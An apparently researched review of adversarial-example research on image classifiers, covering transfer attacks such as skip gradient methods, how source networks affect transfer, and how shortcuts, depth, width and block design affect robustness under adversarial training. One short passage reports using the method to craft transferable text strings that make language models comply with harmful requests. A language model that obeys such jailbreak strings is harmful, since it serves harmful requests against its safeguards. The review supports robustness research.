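The table shows Wu and colleagues' main results as the percentage of images that each target network misclassified. All the attacks took ten steps at ε = 16. In DenseNet-201, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its group. "Diverse inputs" is an earlier method that computes each gradient on a randomly transformed copy of the image. The VGG-19 here has batch normalisation.

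| Target network | ResNet-152 as source: PGD | Diverse inputs | SGM | DenseNet-201 as source: PGD | Diverse inputs | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 45.0 | 74.0 | 79.9 | 57.6 | 78.1 | 82.7 |
| SENet-154 | 29.4 | 57.5 | 61.8 | 39.8 | 61.8 | 72.0 |
| Inception v3 | 26.6 | 54.0 | 57.2 | 36.0 | 60.0 | 65.5 |
| Inception v4 | 21.0 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 31.8 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 19.1 | 43.5 | 45.4 | 25.9 | 49.0 | 55.0 |

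SGM roughly doubled the transfer success rate of plain PGD perturbations made on ResNet-152. Diverse inputs achieved most of the same gain without using the shortcuts, trailing SGM by only 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points. Plain PGD transfers so poorly that many changes improve it. But SGM also adds to the effect of other methods. Perturbations made on DenseNet-201 with momentum and diverse inputs fooled Inception v3 on 76.7% of images, and adding SGM raised this to 85.7%.

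Wu and colleagues also conclude that perturbations transfer better when the source has more shortcuts. Their results against Inception v3 support this only in part. With plain PGD, attacks from all five ResNets, which had 18 to 152 layers, succeeded between 22.8% and 26.6% of the time. With SGM at γ = 0.5, ResNet-34 reached 43.4% and ResNet-101 only 38.4%, although ResNet-101 has about twice as many blocks. These two networks use different kinds of block, and the trend holds better among networks that use the same kind. Against VGG-19, the older methods did worse as the source ResNet got deeper. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because networks of similar depth share more weaknesses.

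SGM helps much less against adversarially trained targets. Wang, Mo and colleagues attacked three such models with PGD perturbations generated on ResNet-50, and SGM raised the success rates from 21.3% to 22.4%, from 8.8% to 11.0% and from 4.0% to 4.5%.

### Short paths without shortcuts

The 2024 extension applies the same idea to other architectures. A transformer block has two shortcuts, one around its attention layer, which mixes information between patches of the image, and one around a small fully connected network. SGM multiplies the gradient by γ in both the attention branch and the fully connected branch.

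Inception v3 has no shortcuts. Its basic block runs several branches of one to three convolutions in parallel and combines their outputs. Wang, Mo and colleagues multiply the gradient by γ at every convolution, so the gradient through a branch with three convolutions is scaled by γ³, compared with γ for a branch with one. The table shows the success rates of PGD alone and PGD with SGM, at ε = 16 and γ = 0.6. ViT-B is a standard vision transformer.

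| Source network | Target VGG-16 | Target SENet-154 | Target Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.0 → 58.7 | 17.8 → 37.9 | 13.7 → 27.0 |
| ViT-B | 16.3 → 21.0 | 7.6 → 10.7 | 7.6 → 9.1 |
| Inception v3 | 29.7 → 45.4 | 11.8 → 20.1 | 29.6 → 44.9 |

Inception v3 gained far more than ViT-B and, against two of the three targets, slightly more than ResNet-50. The gain therefore seems to come from having paths of different lengths, and shortcuts are only one way to provide them. However, the comparison understates the gain for ResNet-50, which did best with γ near 0.2, whereas the best value for Inception v3 was about 0.6.

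It is less clear why short paths should help. Wu and colleagues believe that shortcuts expose low-level information about the image, which different networks are more likely to share. For a single residual block with two input values, the 2024 extension proves that some γ below 1 turns the perturbation at least as far towards images that are untypical of their class as γ = 1 does. Earlier work had linked that direction to better transfer. But the proof requires conditions on the block's derivatives that nobody has checked in a real ResNet.

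SGM also works outside vision. Wang, Mo and colleagues used it to find meaningless strings of text that make a language model comply with harmful requests. They optimised each string over several prompts on Vicuna-7B and tested it on other models. With SGM, the success rate against Pythia-12B rose from 50.5% to 70.0%, though this is an average of only two runs.

Altering the backward pass has since become a common way to improve transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, lists SGM beside a method for transformers that ignores the gradient through the attention branch. It also lists linear backpropagation, which passes the gradient back through every ReLU in a VGG network as if none were switched off, so chained networks can also be made better sources of transferable attacks, even without shortcuts.

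### Is VGG or ResNet the better source?

Both SGM studies improved transfer from residual networks, but neither tested a chained network as a source, so they don't show which kind is the better source. Two studies from 2018 compared the two kinds and reached opposite conclusions. Su and colleagues tested all 306 ordered pairs of their 18 networks and found that perturbations from VGG-16 and VGG-19 transferred best under every attack they tried. They suggest this is because other networks developed from VGG's simple convolutional design. Folz and colleagues found that ResNet-50 was the best of four source networks.

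ResNet-50's lead over VGG-16 was small under FGSM, the attack behind that ranking. The fairest comparison uses AlexNet and Inception v3, the two targets that both sources attacked. The published raw results appear to swap the source and target labels, since otherwise some networks would be more accurate under attack than on clean images. With the labels corrected, perturbations at ε = 8 lowered AlexNet's accuracy from 56.5% to 41.2% when they came from ResNet-50 and to 43.5% when they came from VGG-16. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 54.7% with ResNet-50 as the source and to 58.7% with VGG-16. ResNet-50 also had an advantage because its targets included VGG-16, the easiest of the four networks to fool.

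A larger budget or more steps can't explain why VGG came first in the study by Su and colleagues. That study used iterated FGSM with ε up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 brightness levels, nearly ten times the budget in the FGSM comparison above. Folz and colleagues also ran an iterated attack, with ten steps of up to 8 levels each, which could change a pixel value by 80 levels. At that budget, ResNet-50's lead over VGG-16 was larger than in the FGSM comparison. Perturbations from ResNet-50 left Inception v3 with 17.4% accuracy, compared with 28.7% for those from VGG-16, and AlexNet with 8.7%, compared with 12.7%.

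The handling of image size may explain some of the success of attacks transferred from VGG networks. Su and colleagues found that resizing a perturbed image makes it much less effective on another network, so they cropped images that were too large for the target and put a white border around those that were too small. VGG networks normally take images 224 pixels wide and Inception v3 takes 299, so the border would fill about 44% of the picture. The border alone could cause errors, which would then count as successful attacks from VGG.

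However, DenseNets normally take images of the same size as VGG networks, and attacks made on them did not transfer as well. The VGG networks also led in targeted attacks, which counted as successful only if the target network ranked the chosen label among its top five. The border may have enlarged VGG's lead, but it probably did not create it. Folz and colleagues do not say how they matched image sizes, but VGG-16 and ResNet-50 usually take the same size, so any resizing should have affected both sources alike.

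The remaining possible explanation is that the networks themselves differed. Su and colleagues used the revised ResNet-v2 design, whereas Folz and colleagues cite the original one. The VGG-16 networks also differed: one classified 71.5% of clean images correctly and the other 73.3%. The more accurate one may have had batch normalisation, which could make its gradients less steady and so less useful for attacking other networks. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test by using both versions of each network as sources against the same targets.

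*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the choice of source network can by itself produce high transfer rates, and that the usual test, which uses one undefended ResNet-50 as the source, can overestimate how well an attack transfers.

### Withstanding attacks and supplying them

A network's value as a source is a separate matter from its own robustness, and a short calculation shows why. Let s be the source's gradient and t the target's, both with respect to the image. To first order, the perturbation ε·sign(s) raises the target's loss by

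ε Σ tᵢ·sign(sᵢ).

The transferred perturbation depends only on the signs of the source's gradient s, not on its size, which affects how easily the source itself can be fooled. If the two gradients agree in sign at a share p of the pixel values, and agreement is unrelated to the size of tᵢ, the transferred perturbation has 2p − 1 times the effect of a white-box one, or a tenth when p = 0.55. This may be why transfer attacks need budgets such as ε = 16, while a white-box attack can reduce both VGG and ResNet classifiers to nearly zero accuracy by changing pixel values by about one brightness level.

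An attack can also become more successful on its source network with little change in how well it transfers. When Wu and colleagues used ten steps instead of one, their attack's success rate on ResNet-152, the source network, rose from 71.5% to 99.9%, but its transfer rate to SENet-154 and the three Inception networks changed by less than one percentage point. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Su and colleagues found that perturbations from VGG-16 worked well on Inception-v2, but those from Inception-v2 did not work well on VGG.

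It is less clear whether robust networks tend to make better or worse sources. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack and used one from each tenth of the ranking as a source. The correlation between robustness and transfer lay between −0.5 and 0.5, depending on the attack. With only ten networks, a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test could have missed a moderate link. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) argues that robust models make better sources. Wang, Mo and colleagues cite earlier work in which using a slightly robust source improved transfer by more than ten points.

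SGM's success is therefore not evidence that residual networks are easier to attack. Ten-step PGD succeeded against ResNet-152 on 99.9% of images with or without SGM. SGM improved the one-step attack on the source network from 71.5% to 76.9% at ε = 16, and it helped attacks on the residual networks at all but the smallest budgets. If an altered gradient gives a better single step than the true gradient, the true gradient must be a poor guide over that distance. This supports the suspicion that one-step attacks made ResNet-101 look too robust in the segmentation study.

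ResNet-152 seems harder to fool than VGG-16 with perturbations from an unrelated network. In the 2024 extension, plain PGD perturbations from Inception v3 fooled VGG-16 on 29.7% of images and ResNet-152 on 13.8%. Those from ViT-B fooled them on 16.3% and 8.0%. Some of these errors may have been present before the attack, probably more of them for VGG-16, because the researchers chose images that the source networks, which included neither target, classified correctly. These earlier errors are unlikely to account for the 16-point gap with Inception v3.

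The order reversed when the perturbations came from ResNet-50, which fooled ResNet-152 on 54.5% of images and VGG-16 on 45.0%. Su and colleagues, using much larger budgets, found transfer rates close to 100% between ResNets of different depths. A residual network's resistance to transferred perturbations thus depends on the attacker not having another residual network, and pretrained ResNets are free to download.

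## Shortcuts and network shape under adversarial training

After standard training, a strong attack reduces the accuracy of both chained and residual classifiers to nearly zero, which leaves little to compare. After adversarial training, both kinds keep some robust accuracy, and the published gap between them is wider and does not close under stronger attacks. One theory is that such a gap arises during training, because a deep network without shortcuts may be unable to fit perturbed images at all. Another is that shortcuts help a trained network resist perturbations. The experiments so far hardly distinguish between these explanations.

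### What adversarial training does to the weights

Yang and Schoenholz's analysis of very wide random networks belongs to mean-field theory, which Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2023), in *Adversarial Training from Mean Field Perspective*, extended to adversarial training. Their networks have L fully connected layers of N neurons each, and the weights start as independent random numbers with variance σ²/N. The adversarial loss is the largest change in the outputs that an attacker can cause within the budget:

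max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖.

Training minimises the sum of this and the ordinary loss on clean images. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, has a similar form.

A ReLU network is linear over small regions, so its input Jacobian determines how far the outputs can move. In a wide random network, each entry of the Jacobian behaves like an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance ω^L/d, where d is the number of input values and

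chained network: ω = ασ²

residual network: ω = 1 + ασ².

For ReLU, α is 1/2. The extra 1 in the residual network comes from the shortcut. The adversarial loss is then at most

ε · β · ω^(L/2),

where β depends on how we measure the perturbation and the change in the outputs. If we take the largest single entry of each, β is √(2d/π), or about 22 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

At the start of training, this bound is worse for a residual network. Chained ReLU networks usually start with σ² = 2, which gives ω = 1 and makes the bound independent of depth. With the same weights, a residual network has ω = 2, and its bound at 20 layers is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as high. Smaller starting weights reduce the difference, but ω can't fall below 1 in a residual network. With ασ² = 0.1, the bound still grows 2.6-fold over 20 layers.

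The theory therefore predicts no inherent resistance to perturbations in residual networks, but it doesn't show that they are easier to fool. By the same formulas, a random change of ε to every pixel typically moves each output by εω^(L/2). On MNIST, the worst perturbation moves an output about 22 times as far as a random one, with or without shortcuts. The shortcuts make these random networks more sensitive to all kinds of small changes, much as multiplying all the class scores by a constant would.

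### Why deep chained networks can stop learning

The bound depends on the weights only through the sum of their squares, so minimising it pulls every weight towards zero. For a chained network early in training, Kumano and colleagues derive

σ²(t) = σ²(0) · (1 − εαβ · ω(0)^(L/2−1) · t/N),

where t is the training time. The weights of a wider network shrink more slowly.

Smaller weights also weaken the gradient. Between the last layer and the first, its mean square changes by a factor of ω^L. Kumano and colleagues count a network as trainable while this factor stays between a lower limit m and an upper limit M. For a chained network, this means

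m^(1/L) ≤ ασ² ≤ M^(1/L).

With m = 10⁻⁴, ασ² must stay above 0.63 at 20 layers and above 0.79 at 40. A network that starts with ασ² = 1 can therefore lose 37% of its weight variance at 20 layers, but only 21% at 40.

A residual network needs only ασ² ≤ M^(1/L) − 1. There is no lower limit on ασ², because the shortcuts would carry the gradient back even if every weight were zero. Adversarial training can help a residual network by shrinking its weights. If a 20-layer residual network starts with ασ² = 1, the mean square of its gradient grows by a factor of about a million on the way back, and adversarial training reduces that factor.

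The time a chained network takes to reach its lower limit is proportional to

(1 − m^(1/L)) · N / ε.

This time doubles when the width doubles, halves when the budget doubles, and falls by 44% when the depth goes from 20 to 40 layers. Standard training has no adversarial term that shrinks the weights, and researchers have used carefully chosen starting weights to train chained networks of 10,000 layers.

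Kumano and colleagues checked the prediction on MNIST with ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. A chained network with 20 layers of 256 neurons could not fit the training images, but one with 512 neurons per layer could. With standard training, the networks reached high accuracy at every depth and width tried. The result supports the theory's account of width, but the networks were all chained, so it doesn't test the claim that residual networks would have succeeded. The theory also doesn't predict exactly where training starts to fail. Kumano and colleagues chose the training time that best matched the results.

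In a separate test, the weight variance of a ten-layer chained network declined along the predicted line, but only by about 0.1% in 2,000 steps. In a 20-layer network, it has to fall by 37% to reach the network's limit. How fast the variance falls depends on the learning rate, so it may well have fallen that far in the networks that failed. Measuring those networks' weights and gradients would show whether they failed for the predicted reason.

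The theory also covers only the early part of training, and some of its predictions diverge from measured behaviour later. It assumes infinitely wide layers and works well in practice above about 1,000 neurons, but the networks in the MNIST test have only 256 and 512.

The theory also leaves out batch normalisation, which may matter more. Halving all the weights just before a normalisation layer leaves that layer's output unchanged, so shrinking weights in a chained network with batch normalisation would not weaken the signal in the way the theory describes. The argument therefore applies best to deep, narrow chained networks without normalisation. VGG-16 has no normalisation, but with 16 layers it could lose 44% of its weight variance before reaching the limit.

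If the theory is right, shortcuts help because they let a deep network learn from adversarial training. A chained network that is wide or shallow enough to learn the same task should then have no disadvantage.

### Chained and residual networks after adversarial training

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained several architectures, including a chained network and networks with short paths, on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. WRN-34-12 is a wide residual network with 34 layers and 12 times as many channels as the basic design. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent at the point in training where it did best under 20-step PGD.

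| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (chained) | 9.2 | 77.8 | 56.7 | 45.5 | 39.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.0 | 86.1 | 66.6 | 54.8 | 50.3 |
| WRN-34-12 (residual) | 66.5 | 87.2 | 66.3 | 53.1 | 49.2 |

VGG-11 is nine to ten points behind the other two under AutoAttack. WRN-34-12 leads VGG-11 by 9.6 points under FGSM and by 9.3 under AutoAttack. VGG-11 loses 12% of its robust accuracy when the attack changes from PGD to AutoAttack, while WRN-34-12 loses 7%. This is the reverse of the pattern among the ImageNet classifiers with standard training. A weak attack is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

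VGG-11's lower clean accuracy explains only part of its lower accuracy under AutoAttack. VGG-11 also keeps a smaller share of its clean accuracy under attack, 51% compared with 58% for DenseNet-121 and 56% for WRN-34-12. Size does not explain this difference, since DenseNet-121 is the smallest of the three networks.

Depth might explain the gap, because VGG-11 has only 11 layers. The failure that Kumano and colleagues describe is also less likely in such a shallow network, which could lose more than half of its weight variance before reaching the limit. DenseNet-121 isn't strictly a residual network, because it concatenates earlier outputs instead of adding them, although it also gives the gradient short routes back. The table shows that two deep networks with short paths beat a shallow chained one, but not how much the paths contributed.

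Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) made a closer comparison in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*. They removed the shortcut from the standard residual block, kept its convolutions, and adversarially trained the resulting chained networks on CIFAR-10 at several sizes. They published the results only as curves and did not discuss them. They take it as well established that residual networks are more robust, and cite *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, which tested ordinary networks only with FGSM.

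The curves for accuracy under 20-step PGD, with and without shortcuts, share an axis that runs from 52% to 57%. If that axis covers all the data points, removing the shortcuts lowered accuracy by at most about five percentage points, and chained networks of up to 70 layers learned from adversarial training. This would fit the theory's exception for wide networks, since the largest chained network had about a thousand channels in its last layers. Batch normalisation probably helped as well.

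In the supplement, Huang, Lu and colleagues plot two versions of the chained block, one with normalisation and ReLU before each convolution and one with them after. The plot's axis runs from 37.5% to 55%, but that range covers two attacks as well as the two versions. The order of operations may therefore matter more to a chained network than the missing shortcut. Putting normalisation and ReLU first also substantially improved the standard residual block.

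In *Sparsity Meets Robustness*, the adversarially trained ResNet-20 did worse without its shortcuts, which is consistent with the VGG-11 comparison. Neither result shows whether the chained network was less resistant to attack or had simply learned less.

Another experiment by Huang, Lu and colleagues isolates the effect of adding shortcuts to a large residual network that already had many. A squeeze-and-excitation (SE) module multiplies each channel by a learned factor between 0 and 1. Adding these modules to the network lowered its robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.5% to 56.9%. Adding a shortcut around each module then raised it to 57.9%, with no extra parameters. Under 40-step C&W, the same shortcuts raised robust accuracy from 54.5% to 56.0%.

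With the shortcut, each channel's factor lies between 1 and 2, so the module can no longer switch a channel off. Huang, Lu and colleagues believe the original module suppresses or amplifies some channels too much. The result shows that a shortcut can improve robustness under adversarial training, but for a reason specific to this module.

The matched chained and residual networks of He and colleagues would allow a better test. A researcher could train them with PGD at several widths and measure robust accuracy on both the training and test images. If shortcuts mainly help with learning, the chained networks should have lower robust accuracy than the residual ones on the training images, and the gap should narrow as the networks get wider. If shortcuts also add resistance to attack, a residual network should have higher robust accuracy on the test images than a chained network that fits the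 training images equally well.

### Where to put depth and width

Shortcuts make very deep networks practical, which raises the question of whether depth helps under adversarial training. Kumano and colleagues give a reason for doubt. They measure a network's capacity by the Fisher–Rao norm, which reflects how strongly the outputs respond to changes in the weights. For a chained network with K outputs, its expected value early in training is

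LK · (1 − εαβL · t/N).

A network's initial capacity is proportional to its depth, but capacity declines at a rate proportional to depth squared. A network twice as deep therefore needs to be four times as wide to offset the faster decline. There is a related result for residual networks.

Experiments suggest that the position of extra layers matters more than their number. Huang, Wang and colleagues started from WRN-34-10, which has three stages of five residual blocks, each stage at a lower resolution than the one before. They trained all 125 combinations of one, three, five, seven or nine blocks per stage, then varied the widths separately. The table shows some of the results.

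| Blocks per stage | Width factors | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 46.2 | 87.1 | 51.4 |
| 9, 7, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 22.2 | 86.8 | 54.0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 | 87.0 | 54.3 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 | 84.3 | 54.1 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 | 88.1 | 55.4 |

The standard shape ranked 45th of the 125. The five best versions all had one or three blocks in the last stage and more in the first two. A network with a narrow last stage and 4.3 million parameters did better than the standard one with 46.2 million. But removing the last stage altogether lowered performance by about two points.

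Huang, Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by how much each network amplifies a perturbation. They used PGD to estimate the largest change in the outputs per unit change in the pixels, averaged over the test images. This ratio fell when they shrank the last stage, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Narrowing the first stage reduced amplification within that stage but not in the network as a whole. They suspect that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output.

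The same network can score differently when retrained. The standard shape scored 51.4% in the depth experiment and 52.0% in the width experiment, and the version with a narrower last stage scored 54.3% in one run and 55.0% in another. Reshaping added two to three points, which is more than this variation. But when Huang, Wang and colleagues applied their rule to other architectures and used AutoAttack, the improvement was only 0.8 points for VGG-11, 0.2 for DenseNet-121 and 0.9 for the wide residual network. A better shape seems to help chained and residual networks about equally, so most of the gap between them remains.

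Huang, Lu and colleagues confirmed the pattern on a larger scale, with 343 combinations of depths and 512 of widths. The most robust networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others, and their last stage was also the narrowest. When the researchers varied the balance between total depth and total width at a fixed amount of computation, deep, narrow networks were more robust than shallow, wide ones.

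This seems to conflict with the theory, in which depth reduces capacity and width preserves it, but some of the conflict may be only apparent. The preferred networks are narrow by the standards of wide residual networks, but even the smallest has between 320 and 896 channels at the outputs of its blocks. Robustness peaked when the number of blocks made up about 70% of the sum of blocks and width factors, and it fell quickly beyond that, which is consistent with very deep networks being too narrow. The theory also covers only early training, without batch normalisation.

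The largest network that Huang, Lu and colleagues recommend has 68 blocks with three convolutional stages each, or more than 200 layers. Kaiming He and colleagues found that, with standard training, a chained network with 34 layers did worse than one with 18. Shortcuts may therefore contribute to robustness indirectly, by making it possible to train the most robust shapes. Confirming this would require training chained networks of the same shapes.

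### Redesigning the residual block

Huang, Lu and colleagues also redesigned the block, as part of a project in which they trained more than 1,200 networks. The table shows the percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 of one very large network, with 262 to 270 million parameters, as they changed its blocks step by step. Every version has shortcuts.

| Block | 20-step PGD | 40-step C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Two 3×3 convolutions | 56.8 | 54.5 |
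| 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions | 57.5 | 55.1 |
| The same, with the 3×3 convolution split into parallel groups | 57.5 | 55.5 |
| The same, with the groups also feeding into one another | 59.5 | 56.9 |
| The same, with an SE module and a shortcut around it | 60.5 | 57.8 |

Repeated runs of the same design typically differed by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the gain of 3.7 points under PGD isn't due to chance. More than half of it came from letting the groups feed into one another.

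The RobustResNet family of networks combines the final block with the preferred shape. Trained with TRADES, the smallest RobustResNet, with 19.2 million parameters, reached 54.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.8% for a standard WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters. A longer training schedule with additional techniques brought the largest RobustResNet, with 147 million parameters, to 61.1% without extra data. This was a record for that setting in 2022, one percentage point above a WRN-70-16 trained with a similar recipe.

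The same experiments also tested group normalisation, which computes the mean and spread within each image, in place of batch normalisation. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell slightly on CIFAR-10, from 51.4% to 51.2%, and more on Tiny-ImageNet, which has more classes, from 16.3% to 13.0%. Batch normalisation therefore does no obvious harm under adversarial training compared with group normalisation. The experiments did not include a network without normalisation, which would be closer to the original VGG-16.

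### Searching for robust connections

*When NAS Meets Robustness* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used an automated search to vary the connections themselves, and compared 1,000 adversarially trained architectures on CIFAR-10. The mean robust accuracy was 50.3%. Most networks were close to the mean, but many did far worse. The 300 most robust networks had visibly different connection patterns from the 300 least robust, and densely connected networks tended to be more robust.

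This correlation is suggestive because a chain is the sparsest way to connect a given number of layers. But a connection in these networks may contain a convolution, so a denser network can also have more weights and do more computation. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a plain shortcut would have the same effect.

Later tests also make dense connections look less important. Huang, Lu and colleagues trained RobNet-large-v2, a network from this search, with TRADES and attacked it with AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 51.7% for an ordinary WRN-28-10 of similar size. Two networks from later searches, AdvRush and RACL, reached 52.9% and 51.4%. Only AdvRush did better than the standard residual design, so a search does not necessarily find a better network.

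### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Recent networks differ from ResNet in ways unrelated to their use of shortcuts, and these differences can have a large effect on robustness. Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, turned ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt-T, a small ConvNeXt. They adversarially trained each version on ImageNet for only 16 epochs, using one-step attacks at ε = 4/255, and tested it on 1,000 images with two of AutoAttack's gradient attacks.

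GELU is a smooth alternative to ReLU. A patch stem replaces the first convolution with one that divides the image into non-overlapping patches. A depth-wise convolution filters each channel separately, and Croce and Hein combined it with layers 1.5 times as wide. The last column of the table shows accuracy under a type of attack that the networks were not trained against, in which the perturbation has a Euclidean length of at most 0.5. All figures are percentages.

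| Network | Clean | ε = 4/255 | Euclidean length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 28.1 | 16.7 |
| with GELU | 61.8 | 29.6 | 13.6 |
| with a patch stem | 61.4 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| with both | 64.4 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| with both and depth-wise convolutions | 64.6 | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 65.2 | 37.9 | 29.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T with Layer Scale removed | 65.2 | 36.5 | 36.7 |

GELU and the patch stem each add little or nothing at ε = 4/255 when used alone, but together they add more than five points. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points, so the small separate effects could be due to chance, but the combined effect is probably real. If the effect of one component can depend this much on another, removing the shortcuts might also be harmless in one network but very damaging in another.

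With 100 epochs of adversarial training, the version with GELU, a patch stem and depth-wise convolutions reached 44.0% at ε = 4/255, compared with 36.7% for a ResNet-50 that had only GELU. ConvNeXt-T reached 46.2%. Among networks from earlier work, XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions, had 41.7%, and DeiT-S, a more conventional vision transformer, had 35.6%.

The type of perturbation can matter more than the choice between these families. A ResNet-50 from earlier work had about the same accuracy as DeiT-S at ε = 4/255 (36.7% and 35.6%), but when the perturbation's Euclidean length was limited instead, its accuracy was 15.6%, compared with 40.1% for DeiT-S. A patch stem alone accounts for much of such a difference, since adding one raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4% in the shorter training.

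None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of shortcuts, because ResNet, ConvNeXt and both transformers all have them. The closest is the test of Layer Scale, which changes the balance between branch and shortcut by multiplying each branch's output by learned factors before the shortcut is added. Adding Layer Scale to ConvNeXt-T raised accuracy by 1.4 points at ε = 4/255, which could be chance, and lowered it by 7.2 points under the Euclidean limit. The balance may therefore affect robustness, but apparently not in the same direction for every kind of perturbation.

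### Architecture compared with data and training

The table lists the main effects on CIFAR-10 as percent accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The first, fourth and last rows come from Huang, Wang and colleagues, and the others from Huang, Lu and colleagues.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| From VGG-11 to WRN-34-12 | 39.84 | 49.18 | 9.34 |
| Seven times as many parameters (WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16) | 51.66 | 52.80 | 1.14 |
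| New blocks and shape (WRN-70-16 to the largest RobustResNet) | 52.80 | 56.29 | 3.49 |
| TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training (WRN-34-12) | 49.18 | 51.83 | 2.65 |
| Longer training, weight averaging and data augmentation (WRN-70-16) | 52.80 | 60.07 | 7.27 |
| 500,000 extra images and a training method that uses them (WRN-34-12) | 49.18 | 60.96 | 11.78 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the training set-ups differ. Still, once a network is residual, better training and more data seem to matter more than further changes to the architecture, and size alone seems to matter least. The gain from VGG-11 to a wide residual network is nearly as large as the gain from extra data, but it combines the effects of shortcuts, depth, width and everything else that changed.

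The benefit of a better architecture also shrinks as training improves. The largest RobustResNet led WRN-70-16 by 3.5 points with plain TRADES and by 1.0 with the longer recipe. The same change in training cut the smallest RobustResNet's lead over WRN-28-10 from 2.8 points to 1.9. Better training might also close part of VGG-11's gap, but Huang, Wang and colleagues trained it only with ordinary adversarial training and no extra data.

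Training can make an even larger difference on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A WRN-70-16 that Huang, Lu and colleagues trained with TRADES reached 26.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, and their largest RobustResNet reached 29.0%. The top network on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard in April 2026 was also a WRN-70-16, but it was trained with 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reached 42.7%. Better data and training thus added more than 16 points to nominally the same architecture, over five times as much as the new blocks and shape added.

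The second-place network was also a WRN-70-16, made by adding an operation called MeanSparse to the winning network after training. These rankings don't show that a chained network would have done worse with the same data, since a leaderboard ranks only the networks that researchers choose to train and submit. The second network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.8%, apparently two points better than the winner's, but an attack that accounted for MeanSparse reduced it to 42.3%. That 2.5-point error is larger than the gains under AutoAttack that Huang, Wang and colleagues got from reshaping their networks.

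## Processing the input at several scales

The most robust network in the 2017 segmentation study was a version of Deeplab v2 that processes each image at three sizes. Arnab and colleagues concluded that multiscale input processing makes a network more robust. The protection is strong against an iterated attack that uses only one size, but weaker against a one-step attack. It shrinks to a few percentage points in the worst case when the attacker uses all three sizes, and there are signs that even those attacks were not at full strength.

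### How Deeplab v2 merges three scales

Deeplab v2 first makes copies of the image at 50%, 75% and 100% of its width and height. It runs the same network, with the same weights, on each copy, and each run (or branch) gives every position a score for every class. The network then enlarges the score maps to a common size. At each pixel, the most confident prediction wins. If z(s, c) is the score of class c at scale s, the label is the class c with the largest value of

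max over s of z(s, c).

Developers process the input at several scales because objects appear at different sizes in photographs. On clean Pascal VOC images, the half-size branch alone has an IoU of 67.8%, the three-quarter-size branch 71.9% and the full-size branch 73.3%. Merging the three gives 73.9%. The merged and single-scale versions both have a ResNet-101 backbone, so skip connections cannot explain a difference between them.

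### Why resizing might undo a perturbation

Arnab and colleagues suggest that a perturbation tuned to one scale loses its effect at another because convolutional networks are not scale invariant. When an object moves sideways, the same filters respond to it in a new place, but when it shrinks to half its width, a 3×3 filter covers twice as much of its width and the network's activations change considerably. The three branches use the same weights but score differently on clean images, which shows that the network is not scale invariant.

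Resizing can also weaken a perturbation directly. Suppose that halving an image replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with its average. A perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from one column to the next disappears. If the signs are random instead, the average of four values typically has a size of 4, half the original.

Averaging can explain why a fine perturbation fails on a smaller copy, but not why a coarse one fails on a larger copy. An attack on the half-size branch produces a coarse pattern because neighbouring pixels that are averaged together receive the same gradient. Nothing cancels this pattern at full size. If the attack still fails there, it is probably because the full-size branch responds to finer patterns, as the hypothesis predicts.

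### Perturbations tested at other scales

The table shows the IoU ratios that Arnab and colleagues measured on Pascal VOC at ε = 8. The columns show the scale at which they computed the perturbation, and the rows show the network on which they tested it. In each cell, the first figure is for the ten-step targeted attack, and the figure in brackets is for the one-step untargeted attack.

| Tested on | Made at 50% | Made at 75% | Made at 100% | Made on all three |
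|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 18.0 (37.3) | 92.0 (70.5) | 96.9 (84.8) | 20.0 (60.3) |
| 75% only | 99.5 (85.5) | 17.9 (39.7) | 89.9 (62.2) | 20.4 (50.8) |
| 100% only | 100.0 (93.6) | 79.0 (57.9) | 15.5 (37.7) | 16.8 (37.2) |
| All three merged | 99.6 (83.7) | 90.2 (57.6) | 91.9 (62.3) | 21.5 (53.1) |

An iterated attack at full size leaves the full-size branch with 15.5% of its clean score, but the half-size branch keeps 96.9% and the merged network keeps 91.9%. The merged network still includes the full-size branch, so for most pixels that branch's wrong predictions must be less confident than the correct predictions from the other two branches.

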